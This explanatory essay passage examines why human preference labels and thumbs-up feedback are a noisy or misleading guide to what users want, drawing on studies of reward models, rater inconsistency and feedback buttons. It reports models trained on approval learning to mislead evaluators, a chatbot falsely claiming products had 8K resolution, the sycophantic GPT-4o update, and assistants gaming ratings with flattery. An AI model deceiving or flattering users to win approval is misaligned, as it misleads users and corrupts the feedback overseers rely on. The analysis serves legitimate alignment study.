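The table shows the result for a pair where people pick A 90% of the time.

| Labels reversed | Recorded wins for A | Fitted utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap halves when about 20% of the labels are wrong, but A stays ahead until half are wrong, so the results of a test that only counts winners hardly change. A halved gap therefore matters less for a program that uses only the order. However, chance errors can reverse a smaller gap more easily. With 10% of labels reversed, 11% of Wu's test pairs had a different winner, but this had little effect on accuracy because some changes corrected predictions and others made them wrong.

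In a further test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers, and the model trained on the original labels scored the result. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. But even the worst model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

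The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners, most of the signal survived. Reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller model changed its winner on 40% of test pairs rather than 23%.

Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what the model learns. In Bradley-Terry training, each pair adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability that the model currently gives to the losing answer. This is about 0.50 for a correctly labelled close pair, but only 0.05 for a correctly labelled pair with a score gap of 3, from which the model has little left to learn. Clear pairs may also repeat one another. If thousands of labels favour coherent answers over gibberish, the correct ones can outweigh the reversed ones, whereas few other labels address a given fine distinction.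 Wu's explanation is incomplete, though, because a reversed label on a clear pair pushes the scores in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.50 on a close pair.

The test also distorts the labels more than ordinary indecision would. Wu reversed every label on the closest pairs, but someone who can't choose between two posters would pick the "wrong" one about half the time. Labels from such indecision tend to cancel out, while consistently reversed ones teach the model the opposite of what people preferred.

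### The same people, the same pairs

Asking someone the same question again tests stability more directly. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) did this with 404 people, who chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled.

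People departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and were least consistent when the pair involved many trade-offs. Someone answering at random would depart from their usual answer about 34–38% of the time over six to ten answers, so even the hard choices weren't arbitrary. However, these were weighty decisions, which people may consider more carefully than a choice between posters.

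In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance. The scale also allowed "about the same", so some of the remaining cases may be ties rather than reversals.

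Ignoring ties, a repeat rate of 68% would result if people had stable utilities and picked the answer they valued more 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). It would also result if people had a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because all three answers would match 52% of the time under both. Asking eight times would, because all eight answers would match on 17% of pairs under the first and 37% under the second. A repeat rate of 68% is therefore consistent with stable preferences but doesn't establish one for any particular pair.

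Consistency is higher in some other tasks. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large evaluation of answers in several languages, human judgments were over 90% consistent on average when the same two answers were shown in reverse order. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the first, even after a substantial delay. This is a much easier standard to meet, because a one-point change counts as consistent and changes of taste or mood affect similarity ratings less than they affect choices about which text to receive.

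Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had scored the same answer to the same message at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected the cases for their inconsistency, so these proportions don't describe ratings in general. The greeting example illustrates that people can't report a preference about something that gives them almost no basis for one.

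### Order, wording and format

Averaging many selections reduces random noise but doesn't remove a consistent bias. Suppose a user slightly prefers poster A to poster B, with a utility gap of 0.4, and whichever poster is on the right gets a bonus equivalent to 0.8. The table gives the chance that the user picks A more often than B.

| Arrangement | After 1 selection | After 25 | After 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
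| No position effect | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| B always on the right | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Positions shuffled each time | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

If users pick the output on the right because of its position, and B is always on the right, collecting more selections strengthens the mistaken inference that they prefer B. Shuffling the positions turns this bias into ordinary noise.

Real order effects on people seem to be smaller than that. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the order of two answers made a 5.1% difference to which one annotators preferred. If position were the only cause, that would correspond to a utility bonus of only about 0.1 on an evenly matched pair. Position might not be the cause, because stronger models may have written more of the answers in the favoured position. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), raters also scored the second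 of two answers higher, by an estimated 2.6 points out of 100.

Broukhim and colleagues found a much larger problem with format. They had 94 people rate answers to 100 prompts, with some reading the answers and others hearing a synthetic voice speak the same words. A single reader's ratings had a reliability of 0.24, where 1 would mean that the ratings reflected only differences between the answers. The reliability of an average over k raters is

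k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. With nine readers, it rises to 0.74. For listeners, averaging raised it from 0.31 to 0.81.

Yet the readers' and listeners' averages favoured the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement is noise that averaging didn't remove, since agreement improved when the researchers counted only clear winners. But the effect of format also varied between prompts by more than chance would explain. Adding readers would give a more precise estimate of what people like to read, without making it a better guide to what they like to hear. A poster program faces the same problem if its user judges thumbnails on a phone but hangs the poster on a wall.

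The wording of a question is harder to deal with than the position of the options because no wording is neutral. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* asked people to compare clips of a vehicle moving through a simple game. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the standard the researchers intended, though the effect was statistically significant only in some settings. Training people to apply a standard worked better. The rewards in the game stayed the same, so a different answer to a reworded question doesn't prove that a person's underlying values have changed, since they may be applying the same values to a different question.

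Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of how harmful chatbot requests were when two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of pairs and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Less consistent raters gave harm scores that were about 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Averaging everyone's scores therefore doesn't cancel out the inconsistency. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, though, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever they think.

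### Users who find out by looking

Some users start without a settled view of what they want. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for an essay in "a unique tone" but can't say what tone. The user finds one draft too personal and the next too distant, and only then realises that they want something restrained but still revealing.

To train language models for such cases, the researchers built a simulated user whose wants form a tree from broad to specific, such as "an animal", "a pet" and "a cat". At first it can express only the broad ones. It discovers a more specific want when the model asks directly about it or produces something that satisfies it, and near misses can also help. When the researchers only instructed one model to help users discover what they wanted, it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its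 discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Models trained with the simulated user did better. In a study with 75 people, participants were also more satisfied and finished writing tasks faster with the trained models.

The tree contains every want the simulated user could discover. A model can reveal these wants but can't add new ones, and the user never changes their mind. The researchers acknowledge that real people may form an intent entirely through the conversation, which gives the model more influence over what they end up wanting. The 75 participants' satisfaction is consistent with either discovering wants they already had or forming new ones through the conversation.

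A developer could test whether the first menu influences later choices by randomly giving similar users different first menus. Suppose some start with woodcuts and others with watercolours, and everyone later sees the full range of styles. If the first group still chooses woodcuts far more often than the second, the first menu helped to create that preference. Those users may be delighted with their woodcuts, and their preference can be worth satisfying, but their selections wouldn't show that woodcut was the best style for them.

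In such sessions, the first click may mean little more than "show me more like this". Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment. The usual calculation has the same flaw, because it assumes fixed utilities and gives the first selection as much weight as the last. Suppose the user picks a warm poster three times, then sees some cool ones they like and picks a cool poster twice. A simple count favours warm by 3 to 2. If each selection counts 70% as much as the one after it, cool leads by 1.70 to 1.07.

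Giving more weight to recent choices isn't always right, though. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case their later choices were the better guide, or they may have been getting tired, in which case the earlier ones were. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell which is true of a given person from choices alone, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. People's explanations are unreliable too, so the poster program could first show one of the early pairs again. If the user now picks the other poster, the program could ask whether they have changed their mind about the colours.

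## When approval is mistaken for what users want

A user can sincerely choose a poster they don't want, and make the same choice a week later. Suppose poster A advertises an open day at the lighthouse but has the wrong date. The user loves the drawing, skips the small print and accepts the poster. The program records the approval, but the user would have rejected the poster if they had read the date.

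An acceptance reveals more about such an error when the user is more likely to notice it. In this invented example, the poster is worth 3 to the user with the right date and −1 with the wrong one, and their threshold for accepting is 1. The user accepts with probability 0.88 if they haven't noticed anything wrong and 0.12 if they have.

| Chance that the user notices a wrong date | Chance of accepting if the date is wrong | Acceptance multiplies the odds that the date is right by | Rejection multiplies the odds that the date is wrong by |
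|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

If users accept a design without reading the date on it, even a thousand acceptances are no evidence that the date is right. Those acceptances can still be good evidence about the colours, which users can judge on screen, but users may have no way to check whether the file will print sharply.

### Mistaken beliefs and temptation

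The usual choice model assumes that people know what they are choosing. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, dropped that assumption for imaginary people looking for lunch in a small town. These people follow the same exponential rule as before, but apply it to expected utility, which depends on their beliefs about the town. In one example, somebody takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian cafe. They may have liked the cafe best, or they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. A program that assumes everyone knows the opening hours excludes the second explanation.

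The model also accounts for temptation. It multiplies the value of anything d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means a more impatient person. Under this rule, called *hyperbolic discounting*, people can change their minds as a reward gets close. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

Suppose k is 1, donuts are worth 8 on arrival and −4 one step later, and the cafe is worth 2 on arrival and 6 one step later. Without discounting, the cafe has the higher total value, at 8 compared with 4 for the donuts.

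| Where the person is | Steps to the donut shop | Steps to the cafe | Discounted value of donuts | Discounted value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 9 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| At the door of the donut shop | 0 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.7 |

A person sets out for a cafe and ends up eating donuts. Someone with the same tastes who expected to give in to temptation would take a longer route to avoid the donut shop. The detour is evidence that they prefer the cafe and that they expect the donuts to tempt them. The program uses Bayes' rule to infer utilities, beliefs, impatience and choice noise together.

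Evans and colleagues then gave the program three lunch choices by one person, who ate donuts twice and took the detour to the cafe once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. Their model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three choices, 54% also said the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. So people don't simply count choices, but they were split nearly evenly, and nobody could check who was right because the diner was imaginary.

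A program flexible enough to explain any choice as a lapse might overrule a user who just likes donuts. Evans and colleagues note that a few actions often fit several quite different sets of preferences. A user of the poster program might accept a mediocre poster because doing so ends the work immediately, while the benefit of another round comes later. If the user accepts late at night and reopens the project in the morning, the program has some evidence of this kind of lapse, much as the detour was evidence about the donuts.

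### Ratings before and after the outcome

A more direct test is to ask people again once they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a chatbot that gives shopping advice. They trained two versions, using a larger language model as a simulated customer. One version learned from ratings the customer gave right after the conversation. The other learned from ratings the customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase, such as whether the television had the 8K resolution they needed.

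Two hundred people then used one version or the other. They couldn't see the products' features, so they had to ask the chatbot. They decided whether to buy, rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret. The utility score below is −1 for a purchase that fails the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

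| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so those ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to avoid the one that most buyers regretted using. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did.

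Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcome helps even if it is somewhat inaccurate, because the chatbot can't improve it by exaggerating. This is a strong result for purchases with a clear requirement. Taste in posters is harder to infer, since the user may never find out whether a choice was right. Still, a program could show the poster at full size on a picture of a wall before asking the user to judge it, which would at least reveal lettering too small to read.

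People can approve of wrong answers even when their only task is to find errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training the model on human approval made it more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programming problems. Nobody had intended this, and people missed the errors because they ran out of time to check, not because they were careless.

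### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked good individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

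An added signal can do this without becoming the most important one. The weights and scores below are invented.

| Answer | Score on the main signal | Score on thumbs | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer when thumbs ratings have a weight of 20%, but favours the flattering answer when their weight is 40%, still less than half of the total.

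Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The company went with the users' approval over the testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

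The A/B tests were a weaker check than they seemed, because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs ratings as well as side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should score well on thumbs ratings whether or not it has become more useful. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, so their doubts provided information that adding more users to the test might not have.

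OpenAI released several changes together, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. OpenAI says memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It also says the new signal is often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That is consistent with the table about the wrong date, where a rejection was stronger evidence than an acceptance. A developer could keep using thumbs-down to find faults while giving thumbs-up much less weight.

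OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later said it would block releases over problems with model behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Long-term satisfaction is a better target if users eventually find out what was wrong with the advice, but someone who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement may never learn how staying would have turned out.

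### Why people approve of flattery

Experiments suggest that the GPT-4o testers' reaction was normal. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers, which could harm their judgment, about 9% higher in quality than other answers. This happened in both imagined situations and live conversations.

People also choose flattery when they have something to compare it with. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. They picked the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that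 it gave the most useful advice.

Some of these choices may reflect what the user wanted. Someone who wants to feel understood after a bad day may have picked the right response, but a developer would be wrong to treat that choice as evidence that the advice was good.

Users who change their minds provide stronger evidence of a mistake. Sharma and colleagues found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations that could distort people's beliefs or actions. They also found users who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it, some writing, "It wasn't me." The researchers couldn't tell how common such regret is, because they could only see single conversations and most people wouldn't come back to report it. The thumbs also applied to whole conversations, so a user could have approved of one helpful answer in a worrying exchange. Sharma and colleagues leave open another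 explanation, that many people simply want to defer to someone else.

### Who presses the thumb

The few people who rate answers may not represent everyone else. Users of the Google coding assistant studied in *Reading Between the Lines* rated only about 0.6% of turns, so the researchers also used a language model to detect approval or frustration in what programmers typed next. This gave a signal for about 8% of turns, with roughly 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive. People seem to complain when they need a better answer and otherwise move on, so the lack of praise in this data is weak evidence of the tool's quality.

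The pattern is similar in a widely used Chinese assistant. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 400,000 turns and found that likes and dislikes were extremely rare compared with signals from users' actions. They then looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations.

| Sign of dissatisfaction | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeating the question | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing the question | 4,773 |
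| Moving on too fast to have read the answer | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the answer | 187 |
| Pressing "dislike" | 65 |

Users repeated questions about 160 times as often as they clicked dislike. Some of them were presumably unhappy and didn't bother to click dislike, but a repeated request is ambiguous too. Someone who asks for another lighthouse poster may like the first and be curious about what else the program can do. Hong and colleagues point out that even sharing an answer can mean that the user liked it or wants to complain about it.

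Surveys give a very different impression of how often people rate answers. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), 76.0% of 526 ChatGPT users said they had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and just over half of those said they did so at least about half the times they used it. Part of the gap may come from how ratings are counted, since one rating in a long conversation covers only a small share of its turns. People who answer surveys about feedback are also probably keener than average to give it. Most respondents saw the buttons as a way to improve ChatGPT's performance, and only 29.0% had ever written a comment, so social or ethical objections would seldom have reached OpenAI this way.

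Low response rates matter most when they differ between satisfied and dissatisfied users. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, but only 0.5% of satisfied users press thumbs-up, while 2% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. Out of 10,000 answers, the developer gets 40 thumbs of each kind and concludes that users are evenly divided. Now suppose the assistant starts ending its answers with a compliment, and satisfied users become twice as likely to press thumbs-up. The share of thumbs-up rises from 50% to 67%, even though no more users are satisfied than before. An assistant trained on thumbs can therefore improve its score by changing who responds.

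### Suggestions that nobody clicks

Treating every unclicked output as a rejection would produce much more data, but most of it would be misleading. OPPO's phone assistant, Xiaobu, shows a few suggested requests when the user opens it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *InitGen* why they don't count an unclicked suggestion as a rejection. The user may have overlooked it because of its position, or preferred one next to it. The generator also produces more suggestions than fit on the screen, and later stages of the system remove some of them, so users never see many of the suggestions.

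Even among the suggestions they saw, users of the existing system clicked only 0.95%. Suppose users click a good suggestion 2% of the time and a poor one 0.5% of the time. A click then multiplies the odds that the suggestion is good by 4, while the absence of a click multiplies the odds that it is poor by only 1.02.

Shi and colleagues therefore label the whole set of suggestions. A set counts as good if the user clicked anything in it and as poor if they saw at least one suggestion and clicked nothing. They exclude sets that never reached the screen. They also reduce the weight of very active users, who would otherwise dominate the data. In a live test, the click rate rose to 1.61%, a large improvement, but the test compared complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of labelling whole sets. It also measured success in clicks, which don't show whether users were glad they had clicked.

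A poster program could apply the same rule to a page of thumbnails. If the user opens one and ignores the rest, the program would count the page as a success but would not conclude that the user dislikes everything further down.

### What people think they are rating

People who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button don't all mean the same thing by it. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied feedback buttons in a project with the online marketplace eBay, described in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They had 24 of the company's experts assess existing designs and asked 13 eBay users to use a prototype to report imagined problems.

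The users readily chose thumbs-down for an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. When they met a technical fault or potentially harmful output, some instead looked for a menu, a customer support link or a way to tell the chatbot directly. This was especially common among people who thought the thumbs only recorded a vote. The thumbs data may therefore be missing the complaints a developer most needs to see, so a low rate of thumbs-down would be poor evidence that an assistant is safe.

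Users also disagreed about what they were rating. Even with only one generated item on the screen, some thought the thumbs referred to that item and others to the feature as a whole. Interpretations varied more when the page combined generated text with recommended products. Placing the thumbs directly on an image reduced the confusion but didn't eliminate it. In the lighthouse case, a thumbs-down could mean "I don't like this poster" or "I don't like posters made by AI", and redrawing the poster would address only the first complaint.

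The study had 13 participants, aged 36 to 70, who responded to made-up problems, so it can show that these misunderstandings happen but not how often. Frik and colleagues still recommend thumbs as the main button, because the alternatives they tried were mostly less popular. One user, for example, said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". The researchers also suggest adding a label that names what the user is rating, such as "Share feedback on image", and a separate option to report a problem.

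### Thanks for a failed attempt

Programs can get far more feedback from what users write, but people are often polite about failure. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested how well a small language model could learn from such feedback. During the day, the model shopped in a simulated online store for simulated users. At night, it trained on the attempts judged successful by a separate model, which read the users' reactions but did not see what the shopping model had bought.

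In one case, the shopping model failed to buy anything, and the user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reading model gave this reply its top score with 92% confidence. Three of five runs trained on one to three such replies on the first night. Their test scores fell to 3 or lower out of 100 and never recovered, mainly because the shopping model stopped buying things. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the average of 62 for runs that trained on the true outcomes.

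A larger model doesn't necessarily solve this. Kongsilp had a larger model write various kinds of example reactions, then interpret them using detailed instructions. The model mistook about half of its own sarcastic replies and half of its politely unhappy ones for approval.

It helped to have the reading model first check whether a reply contained a clear verdict on the result, and ignore the reply if it didn't. The model then mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. It also became stricter about real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. Four of five runs then stayed near the true-outcome runs for two weeks, but by day 60 they had declined to between 9 and 22. By then they were learning from only about two attempts a day, though Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline. The instructions for the stricter version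 also included an example almost identical to the reply above, which makes the improvement less impressive.

Reading a user's tone correctly can't help when the user doesn't know the outcome. In a second simulation, the model worked in customer service, and customers couldn't see whether it had changed their booking or order. They thanked it sincerely, and the reading model correctly recognised the thanks, but 80% of the attempts the reading model approved were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of the two models tested went from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Its completion rate also fell, to 13%, when it trained on true outcomes instead, so false approval was probably only part of the cause.

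All the users in these experiments were simulated, and real users may be less polite. A thumbs-up button wouldn't have solved the customer service problem either, because those customers would have pressed it. A program can avoid some of these false successes by combining users' reactions with facts it can verify. For the poster, it could compare the printed date with the one in the user's request before counting the acceptance as a success.

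### What users notice and models miss

User feedback still has value. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that researchers have underrated it because they used language models to judge its benefits. Don-Yehiya et al. took strong answers to 500 difficult questions and had a language model write four flawed versions of each answer, each with a different type of error, such as reversed cause and effect or a missing crucial detail. This produced 2,000 answers with known errors. They then had the same model and a smaller one try to improve these answers with different amounts of simulated feedback.

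| What the feedback revealed | Faults fixed by the larger model | Faults fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row is closest to a thumbs-down. With that single bit of feedback, the larger model fixed about a quarter of the faults it would otherwise have missed, and the smaller model fixed about a fifth. Explanations helped considerably more. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample of 400 answers. The simulated feedback was also always right, whereas real users' ratings are sometimes wrong.

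The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 cases from real conversations, using the corrections people had typed. With the corrections, the larger model resolved 89% of the problems instead of 70%, and the smaller model resolved 53% instead of 26%. This evidence is weaker because a language model judged whether each new answer had addressed the user's complaint, and its verdicts agreed only modestly with a human annotator's. A model that has read the complaint is also bound to address it better, even if the complaint was mistaken.

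Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. They had a strong language model compare it with the answer written without feedback, with ties allowed. For the larger model's answers, the judge preferred the corrected one in 54.6% of the artificial cases and 34% of the real ones. The judge seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections of substance. A developer who relied on such a judge would conclude that users' corrections were making the answers worse.

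Hong and colleagues found a related problem when they asked 26 language models to predict whether users had been satisfied with an answer. The most accurate one identified 89.1% of the satisfying answers but only 61.5% of the unsatisfying ones. A model they trained on real feedback identified 82.1% of the satisfying answers and 72.4% of the unsatisfying ones. Users often objected to long-winded answers or a lack of sympathy, for example, which the other models tended to miss.

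The tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues probably understate how much feedback can reveal about one person's intent. They excluded complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Their filter put more than half of the complaints in real conversations in this category. A capable model might find a wrong date on the lighthouse poster by itself, but it can't work out that this user wants an empty shore.
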